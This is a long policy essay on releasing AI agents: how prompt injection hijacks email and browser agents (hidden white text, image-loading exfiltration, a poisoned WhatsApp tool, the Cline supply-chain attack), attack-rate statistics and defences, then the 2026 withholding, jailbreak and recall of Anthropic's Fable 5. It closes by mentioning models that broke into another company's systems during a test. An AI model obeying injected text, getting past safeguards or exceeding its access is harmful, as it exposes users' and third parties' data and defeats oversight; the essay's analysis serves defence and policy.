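The safety policies that AI companies adopted from 2023 set thresholds for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. An agent that a stranger can trick into forwarding its owner's email crosses none of these thresholds. Developers have therefore decided product by product whether prompt injection should delay a release. They have usually released the agents, with some limits on what they can do.

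In September 2022, people on Twitter discovered that a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model would abandon its task if a tweet told it to ignore its instructions. Simon Willison named the trick "prompt injection", after SQL injection. People mostly joked about it while models could only produce text, but it became dangerous once developers connected models to email accounts, browsers and payment pages.

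### How an email hijacks an agent

A language model takes in one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent's software assembles this sequence from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever the agent has fetched to carry out that request, such as an email. Developers put markers between these parts and train the model to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are also tokens, and the model has only learned to follow them most of the time. Nothing in the software stops the text of an email from influencing what the model does next, and the agent could not answer the email without some influence from its text.

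Suppose Maria asks her email agent to summarize the day's messages and deal with anything routine. One message is an advertisement for garden furniture. Below the advertisement, the sender has used white text on a white background to ask whoever handles the mailbox to reply with the owner's appointments for next week.

1. The software puts Maria's request and the text of her messages into one sequence.
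2. The model processes the hidden line along with everything else. People often ask for appointments by email, and Maria did say to deal with anything routine.
3. The model looks up her calendar and drafts a reply.
4. The software sends it, and a stranger learns when Maria will be away from home.

The sender did not need a password or any malicious code. Maria had given the agent permission to do each of these things.

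The theft was possible because the agent had access to private data, read text from someone Maria had no reason to trust, and could send information out. Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The agent could not have leaked the appointments without access to a calendar and a way to send data. Some attacks don't require all three conditions. For example, an attacker can delete a user's emails, as Anthropic's testers did, without any way to get data out.

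Data can leave a system through channels that are easy to overlook, such as loading an image. Schneier describes an attack in which the security researcher Michael Bargury shared a poisoned document with a victim's Google Drive. It looked like a company policy on meetings, but it contained a 300-word prompt in white, size-one text. When the victim asked ChatGPT to summarize a meeting, the prompt instructed it to search the Drive for API keys (the passwords that programs use to log in to other services), add them to the end of a web address, and load an image from there. Loading the image sent the keys to the attacker's server.

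### Why training and filters fall short

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. OpenAI automated much of this for its Atlas browser, as The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* explains. An attacking model proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which simulates the agent's response and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses the record to revise the injection and tries again. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that worked. After one such round, the agent no longer obeyed a planted email that had previously made it send a user's resignation, and instead pointed the email out and asked the user what to do.

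Safety classifiers are a second layer. Like the model, they have learned from examples, so an attacker can look for wording that they miss.

Researchers often test a defence with attacks that other people wrote before it existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The team used automated methods that propose a prompt, score the result and revise it, and also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, and the human contestants defeated every defence they faced.

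This is the best evidence that a low score on a fixed test is a poor guide to how an agent will fare against a determined attacker. Maria can't use it to estimate how often her own agent will fail, because few criminals get so much practice, and companies combine several defences where the researchers tested one at a time. But the US government's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, had already found much the same thing with a commercial model. It reported in January 2025 that the best existing attack hijacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time, and that new attacks its testers developed for that model raised the rate to 81%.

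Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. Gray Swan, a security company that runs contests in attacking AI systems, tested Claude Opus 4.5 with very strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, 4.7% succeeded on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 100 attempts 99% of the time. The real figure was much lower, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently.

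The rate also depends on what the agent is doing. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, every attack failed in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts and no extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

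### Designs that limit the damage

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes another approach, which is to assume that some injections will work and restrict what they can achieve. In a post for the centre, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant with its owner's powers that an outsider can always confuse. He recommends using ordinary software, which is not open to prompt injection, to limit the model's actions, and removing the model's access to privileged tools when it handles a stranger's email. He warns that careless use of language models could bring a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused.

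A developer can start by removing one part of the trifecta. The logged-out mode in Atlas removes access to private data. This makes the agent less useful, because it can compare flight prices but can't change an existing booking. Other restrictions barely reduce usefulness. If the software refuses to load images from unknown servers, Bargury's method of extracting the keys fails, and few users will miss the images.

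*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other extracts information from untrusted text, such as emails, but has no tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a security policy.

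If Maria asked CaMeL for a summary, the first model would write a program that fetches her messages, has the second model summarize them and shows her the result. The hidden line under the furniture advertisement could spoil the summary, but it could not make the system send out her appointments, because the program had no step for sending them and was complete before either model read the email.

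CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tests, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. A loss of seven percentage points seems modest in return for a guarantee, but the loss would be greater for the request Maria actually made. She asked the agent to deal with anything routine, and what that involves depends on what the messages say. A developer can fix less of an agent's work in advance when the user wants it to make more of the decisions. Someone also has to write the security policies, and no policy can guarantee that a summary of a dishonest email is true.

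Most companies have settled for asking the user to approve important steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measured how much this helps in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. With a policy that told it when to stop and ask, the rate fell to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its leaks of private data did not fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

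Those tests mainly covered an agent's own mistakes, so the result may not carry over to attacks. A confirmation policy is another instruction in the sequence, so an injection that can make the model ignore Maria's request may also make it ignore the rule about asking her. Developers can avoid this by having ordinary software hold every payment until she clicks to approve it, but people who see many such prompts tend to approve them without reading.

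Approval can also come too early to be useful. In April 2025 researchers at Invariant Labs, a security company, set up a malicious tool alongside a legitimate one that let an agent use WhatsApp. The malicious tool offered a random fact of the day, but later changed its description to include instructions for the agent. The agent then sent the user's message history to an attacker's number through the WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved, and the outgoing message looked ordinary (SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026)).

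### OpenAI's delay and the releases of 2025

In January 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had been slow to launch an agent that could operate a computer, partly because of concern about prompt injection. Anthropic had offered developers a public test version of a similar feature in October 2024, with warnings about the same flaw.

OpenAI released its agent, Operator, later that January, at first only to US subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. The system card described 31 test scenarios for prompt injection. The attacks succeeded in 62% of them without any mitigations and in 23% with the mitigations OpenAI had built into the model. A separate monitor watched for suspicious content and could pause the agent. Operator also asked users to confirm important steps and to type their own passwords. If The Information was right, OpenAI ended the delay when the flaw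 had been mitigated but was still serious. OpenAI had not announced the delay or said what attack success rate would be low enough to end it.

ChatGPT Agent, which combined Operator with OpenAI's research tool, followed in July 2025. CAISI, which had early access, then attacked the released version and found two new security vulnerabilities. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the system's other protections made these useless to an attacker. But CAISI combined them with an injection that hijacked the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

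OpenAI fixed the two vulnerabilities within one business day of CAISI's report. They were ordinary software bugs, so programmers could remove them, as Microsoft had done with Recall's unencrypted database. Prompt injection could still hijack the agent. The episode is a good argument for letting outsiders test an agent before launch, since CAISI found this attack only after customers were using the product. It also shows that a developer can underestimate an injection by considering it in isolation from other flaws.

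Anthropic was more cautious with its Chrome extension in August 2025, limiting it to a small preview even though the 11.2% attack success rate it reported was lower than the 23% for OpenAI's Operator at launch. The figures suggest that the companies had no common standard for acceptable risk, and nobody outside them had set one. They don't prove that Anthropic's agent was safer, because the companies used different tests.

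In December 2025, two months after releasing Atlas, OpenAI conceded that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reported the security update that accompanied this statement. OpenAI wanted people eventually to trust the agent as they would a security-aware colleague. In the meantime, it advised them to use logged-out mode when possible, check confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as "review my email and do whatever is needed."

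That last piece of advice is sensible, but it would rule out Maria's request, which is the kind of chore people buy an agent to do. So in December 2025 OpenAI could recommend its agent for only some of the tasks it was sold to do.

The Decoder objected to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with online scams. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, and people can learn to be more careful, whereas prompt injection exploits the design of the model. The Decoder therefore argued that the comparison shifted responsibility from the company to its users. It is right about responsibility, since users cannot retrain the model. But this doesn't show that the risk is unacceptable, because people also use other technologies with unsolved technical flaws. OpenAI's comparison would be more persuasive if developers reimbursed customers for losses, as many banks do after fraud.

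### Attack rates in 2026

Attack success rates fell sharply during 2026. Gray Swan's benchmark estimates how often at least one of 15 attempts at the same goal succeeds. The Decoder reported Anthropic's results, and the GPT-6 Astra system card gives OpenAI's.

| Model | Success rate within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
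| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |

Comparisons within each company are more reliable than comparisons between the two, because the companies may have used different selections of attacks and safeguards. OpenAI's selection consisted of 1,810 attacks from contests held early in 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. Successful attacks would have caused harms such as stolen or deleted data and unauthorized payments.

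In coding, adaptive attacks also succeeded less often against Fable 5 (0.41%) than against Opus 4.8 (2.09%), according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm that went through the Fable 5 system card.

OpenAI's internal tests distinguish between direct and indirect attacks. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. An indirect attack arrives in outside material, such as the advertisement in Maria's inbox. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, while its predecessor resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) had reported the same gap between direct and indirect attacks in the previous generation. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, another model in Astra's family, resisted 97.13%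 of indirect attacks. If OpenAI used the same test for both, Sol failed about 14 times as often as Astra. Customers who choose between the two on price or speed may not realize that the models also differ in security.

Companies differ in how much they publish about injection tests. When VentureBeat compared them after the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Anthropic reported tests for four kinds of use: coding, browsers, computer use and other tools. OpenAI reported a single score for known attacks on connected services, and Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since dropped that score, because recent models did too well for it to be informative, and added the Gray Swan results. Without comparable figures, customers and regulators cannot tell which agents are safe enough for which jobs.

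A small percentage can still mean many successful attacks. Suppose 0.21% of indirect attacks succeed against an agent used by a million people. Each person's agent reads 20 outside emails or web pages a day, and one in 10,000 contains an attack.

- The agents read 20 million items a day, of which 2,000 contain an attack.
- At 0.21%, about four attacks a day succeed, or roughly 1,500 a year. That is one for every 650 users.
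- At the previous model's rate of 3.77%, about 75 a day would succeed, or 27,500 a year.

The proportion of poisoned items is a guess, and the estimates scale with it. They may also be too high, because OpenAI's test attacks are probably stronger than most of what circulates online. But attackers copy what works, and someone who finds a successful injection can send it to every user of that agent within hours. Successes might therefore be rare for months and then reach thousands in a day. An average doesn't show this pattern, which matters to a developer deciding whether it could shut the agent down in time.

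### Harm outside the laboratory

Prompt injection attempts are becoming more common. The security company Check Point detected about five times as many indirect injections in May 2026 as in March, and by May they made up almost 1% of all the prompts it observed (SmarterArticles). These detections may include tests and false alarms, and an attack that a company detects has often failed.

Most of the famous cases are demonstrations. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025, let an attacker extract a company's data by sending an email that the victim did not have to open. Microsoft fixed it and said that no customers had been affected. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, each in a different way. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, and one attack planted false information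 in an agent's memory. These demonstrations prove that the attacks are possible on products people use, but they are not evidence that criminals have used them.

In February 2026, an attack reached users of Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline used an agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit on its GitHub page. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could write a bug report title that made the agent run commands, and could then steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software. About a week after he published his findings, someone used a stolen credential, apparently obtained this way, to release an altered version of Cline. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours.

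The altered version installed OpenClaw, the agent that had deleted Summer Yue's emails. OpenClaw is not malicious in itself, so the damage was small, but the attacker could as easily have installed software that steals passwords. The victims were Cline's users, who had never dealt with the agent that sorted bug reports and could not have weighed its risks.

Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach through prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. The estimate doesn't measure how often such breaches happen, and an average over breaches serious enough for a company to report will be high.

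Documented harm is therefore small for a flaw that developers have known about for four years. This counts only moderately in favour of the companies that released agents, because most agents had few users and limited powers for much of that time, and the theft of a document often leaves no trace that its owner would notice. A lack of documented harm is also weaker evidence of safety here than it was for recombinant DNA, where researchers could point to millions of clones without a demonstrated hazard. Unlike bacteria, attackers deliberately look for weaknesses, and they have more reason to do so as more people connect agents to their money.

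### Withhold the agent or let users decide?

No agent was secure against prompt injection in 2025, so Schneier wanted people to stop and think before deploying any agent. The Decoder concluded more narrowly that using agents for banking or confidential documents is hard to justify until someone fixes the flaw.

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a post on the security blog mbgsec, agrees that nobody can fix prompt injection but concludes that researchers should publish successful injections. It calls the flaw a design choice that trades off an agent's power against its risk, since a successful attacker can do anything the agent can do for its user. The post compares injections to malware, which has always been a danger on computers that can run any program. Companies sell those computers anyway, and security teams share information about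 new malware so that everyone can defend against it. The post argues for sharing injections in the same way, because a vendor that blocks one prompt and calls the problem fixed gives its customers a false sense of security.

The malware comparison is a fair argument against demanding a perfect fix, because personal computers would still be unreleased if developers had waited until nobody could write a virus for them. But computers became reasonably safe partly because their makers restricted what programs could do without permission, and agents are only beginning to get such restrictions. Classifying injection as a vulnerability rather than a design choice may also have legal consequences, since the EU is preparing to bar products with known exploitable vulnerabilities.

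User choice is a good reason to release an agent when the user bears the risk and understands it, but these conditions are often not met. Maria's inbox contains other people's addresses, medical news and confidences, and those people did not agree to let an agent read them. An employee may connect an agent to a company's files without asking. Few customers can judge what a 2% attack success rate within 15 attempts means for them, even when the developer publishes it.

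Progress since 2025 has weakened the case for withholding every agent. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a comment quoted by Willison (2026). Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, also acknowledged the improvement. An agent that reads public web pages without access to the user's accounts can do little harm even when an attack succeeds, so there was never much reason to withhold one.

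The case for waiting was much stronger for the agents of 2025 that worked inside logged-in accounts, when attackers succeeded in a tenth to a quarter of the companies' own tests. It still applies to an agent that can read everything its owner has stored, take in text from anyone and move money without asking. Developers can release such an agent if they leave out the payment function or have ordinary software require the owner's approval for each payment.

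## Claude Mythos and Fable 5, withheld, released, recalled and restored, April to July 2026

A developer can also leave out a function when the danger comes from how customers might use it. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because the model was too good at breaking into software. In June, Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5, with the hacking skills blocked. Three days later, the US government forced the company to withdraw Fable 5.

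### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that finds software flaws because it is good at reading and writing code, so Anthropic could not simply remove the dangerous skill and keep the useful one. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's April 7 announcement, describes thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the model had found and the software's developers had not known about. Every major operating system and web browser had some. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times.

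An attacker also needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Anthropic tested how well its models could write exploits for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, without some of the browser's usual defences. Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit in 70.8% of its attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic later sold to the public.

Anthropic feared that criminals and hostile states would use Mythos Preview to attack software faster than anyone could repair it. It noted in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. Under the policy, Anthropic had promised to delay only "highly capable" models, and it judged that Mythos Preview was not one, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The company's most costly act of restraint was therefore one it had never promised.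 This is to its credit, but an outsider could not have predicted the decision from the policy or held Anthropic to it.

Anthropic said a wider release would require safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on a less dangerous Opus model. Anthropic did not say how reliable the safeguards had to be, but its condition was more specific than anything OpenAI had announced when it withheld GPT-2.

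### Project Glasswing

Meanwhile, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organizations that could use it for defence. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

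The programme used the delay to find and fix software flaws. Withholding Mythos Preview could only allow time for this work, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, reports that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. They found flaws faster than they could fix them, and Anthropic named checking, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck. An attacker with an equally good model could still find and exploit the unpatched flaws, so the count overstates how much safer the software had become.

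The same post announced access for about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. Widening access had already caused friction with the US government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government approved a list of 111 organizations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. A source close to the company said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. By early June, before Fable 5 was released, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls.

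### How Fable 5's safeguards worked

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for Mythos-level capabilities in general use. On June 9, it launched Fable 5 and called the model's safeguards robust enough. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but Anthropic had described the challenge on June 2 as making safeguards both strong and precise. A plausible explanation is that Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise. Anthropic had not found a way to let the public use Mythos-level hacking skills safely, so it blocked them along with a good deal of harmless work.

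The cybersecurity safeguards have two stages. A small detector called a probe reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation. If the probe detects something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a second AI model, a safety classifier trained on examples of harmful exchanges. The two results together determine whether to block the request. On most of Anthropic's products, a blocked request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

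No classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's to block many requests that were probably harmless, an approach it calls a safety margin. Suppose three people send requests:

- Ann wants ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.
- Ben wants to scan his company's code for a common kind of flaw.
- Carla wants help with a bug in a login page.

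A classifier without a margin would be designed to block Ann and let Ben and Carla through. Ann could then get help by making her request look like Ben's. With a wide margin, the classifier blocks Ben too, so Ann has to make her request look like Carla's, and it is harder to get anything useful for an attack that way. If she gets only slightly past the boundary, she gets the sort of help Ben wanted but still has no ransomware. The margin also means that Ben gets a worse answer, from Opus 4.8, and sometimes Carla does too.

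In its launch post, Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average included many users who never asked about security or biology, so the share must have been much higher for people who work in those fields. Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that its staff could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

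Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went only to Glasswing partners at first.

### What the red teams found

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be unbreakable. It wanted any universal jailbreak to take so long to build that its staff could catch the attacker first. Anthropic reported the main results in the system card for the two models.

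| Who attacked | What they attacked | Result before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, no universal jailbreak, two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
| Private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions, no successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
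| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Exploited a Firefox vulnerability, but found no universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | Got answers to single hacking questions within hours, and some multi-step attacks after about two more days |

The contests are weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests. Participants could not fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might, and most of the attempts were against a different model. The UK institute tested the final safeguards and made substantial progress against them in a few days, but could not reliably get the model to complete a long attack. It warned against treating the time it took as a measure of the safeguards' strength.

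When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it could truthfully report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but the institute, its most successful tester, was still looking. Anthropic had withheld the model for two months, so waiting for the institute to finish would have been a reasonable precaution.

### The recall of June 12

The government acted because of a different group of testers. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to the company. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested he speak to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models (Herrera and Nolan).

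Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials by Friday morning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times beforehand and that nobody had objected.

On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that they did not explain. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. customers had lost access.

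Lutnick's letter required government approval before any foreign national could use the models. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export even when that person is in the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had to exclude everyone. Officials had been asking for a full withdrawal since the morning, and the order led to one without explicitly requiring it.

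### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. She described a simple technique, which Fortune (2026) summarized as "Fix this code." Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to restrict searches for vulnerabilities, but a model has to find the flaws in a program before it can fix them. Someone who reads the repairs can then learn where the original program was weak.

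David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or remove the model, and that "Dario refused" (quoted in the Miami Herald). *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials described the export controls as a last resort and that concerns about unauthorized Chinese access also contributed. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and thought the government would not have acted if the company had paused access or moved to fix the problem.

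Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued that evening, described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration as minor and already known. In the company's later tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single exploit that Fable 5 had written. If these results are right, foreigners denied Fable 5 by the order could still get every capability shown in Amazon's report from a Chinese company.

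Moussouris also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending software need a model to answer.

The evidence supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous this technique was. Much of it comes from Anthropic or a reviewer the company chose, but anyone with access to the older models and Amazon's report could check it. The government had a better argument about what the technique might lead to. Mythos 5 was the strongest hacking model in the world, and only a set of safeguards kept those skills from the public. Someone had just bypassed the safeguards in one place, and on Friday afternoon officials could not rule out that a variation of the technique would bypass more of them. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they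 did not surpass the bar set by Mythos.

That uncertainty could justify a short pause while experts investigated, but it is a weaker justification for a 90-minute deadline or for ordering a recall without telling the developer what the threat was.

### Could any developer meet the government's standard?

Anthropic's broader objection was that a standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so this follows if the government applies the standard to every model. But officials were talking only about models at or above the level of Mythos. A standard limited to those models would keep them off the market until someone invented unbreakable safeguards, while companies could still release weaker ones. Some people would welcome that, though the government never announced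 it as a policy.

Anthropic agreed in principle that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that Anthropic could not fix the flaw, because a model that writes secure code must be able to recognize insecure code, and no classifier can neatly separate defenders' use of that skill from attackers'. He concluded that Anthropic would have to either stop trying to block requests that use the skill or remove much of Fable 5's coding ability.

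Mowshowitz was partly wrong. Within three weeks, Anthropic's new classifier was blocking the reported technique over 99% of the time, and people could still use Fable 5 to write software. The classifier also interrupted ordinary coding more often, which is the trade-off Mowshowitz described, though on a smaller scale than he expected. Anthropic gave no figure for the added interruptions, so it is hard to judge whether the change was worth it. The 99% figure also applies only to the reported technique, and an attacker who knows about the classifier will try another.

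### What ended the recall

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass (Herrera and Nolan). No developer knows how to build such guardrails, so Fable 5 would have stayed off the market indefinitely if the government had held to that condition.

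The government settled for less, and on June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations. The group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government trusted its users. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, nearly 19 days after it went offline.

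Part of the reason was technical. Anthropic had built the new classifier, and researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had tested the safeguards. But Anthropic wrote in its post on the restoration that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the new classifier improved a system that the government's own experts already rated highly, and it can hardly explain by itself why a model that was too dangerous on June 12 was acceptable on June 30.

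The rest of the explanation is a set of promises. Anthropic undertook to:

- give the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
- investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify officials and share the new safeguards with them;
- set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing;
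- work with other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and testing.

In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick said the department could bring them back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

The recall ended much as the gain-of-function funding pause did in 2017, when the government resumed funding because it had adopted a review procedure. In both cases, officials accepted a way of managing the danger without having shown that it was gone. The recall was much shorter than the pause, partly because a single company could agree to the terms. It left other developers unsure what they would have to do in the same position, because the government had not published a standard that Fable 5 failed on June 12 and passed on June 30.

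Anthropic had mitigated the flaw, and it expected people to find more jailbreaks.

### Rating jailbreaks by severity

One reason for the dispute was that nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable 5's return. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

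1. **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models.
2. **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
3. **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

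The four scores add up to a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale: CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, for example because no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it.

Capability gain matters most, because a zero there makes the overall rating CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that uncovers the well-known Log4Shell flaw today rates CJS-0 for this reason, even if the technique works on the first try and is all over the internet.

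Amazon's technique would probably also rate CJS-0 because weaker models could produce everything in the report, even though the technique was easy to use and, after a week of news coverage, easy to discover. Anthropic helped design this scale, which would give a very low rating to the jailbreak that had just cost it nearly three weeks of sales, so others have reason to examine the scale closely.

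The scale is less suited to the government's stronger argument, because it measures what a jailbreak has been shown to do, and officials were also worried about what the same vulnerability might allow next. Raters could account for this by using their power to raise a rating, if they have looked for more dangerous variations. An independent body would be better placed to do this than the developer whose product is at stake.

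Anthropic also opened a channel for researchers to report jailbreaks and began setting up a team to monitor them around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations, but not to withdraw the model, as soon as it confirmed that a jailbreak was of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers were using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks.

### GPT-5.6 and the narrower biology filter

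In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan). An executive order of June 2 had already set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to such models. The government handled GPT-5.6 better than Fable 5 because it asked before the launch, when no customer had come to depend on the model.

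Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it thought the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. On August 7 it introduced a more precise classifier to block fewer harmless questions. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 then usually answered people's questions about their symptoms or laboratory results.

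Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that holding the whole model back until the company had a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocking one subject first and narrowing the block later was sensible, because programmers and office workers got the model in June and the people who had to wait could still use a capable older one. But some were still waiting after the August update. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use it for their research.

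## OpenAI's Astra and the pauses of July to December 2026

On July 21, 2026, nearly three weeks after Fable 5 became publicly available again, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. The dispute over Fable 5 had been about what customers might do with a model, but this incident involved no customers, and one of the models was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed releases and interrupted training and testing.

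### The break-in at Hugging Face

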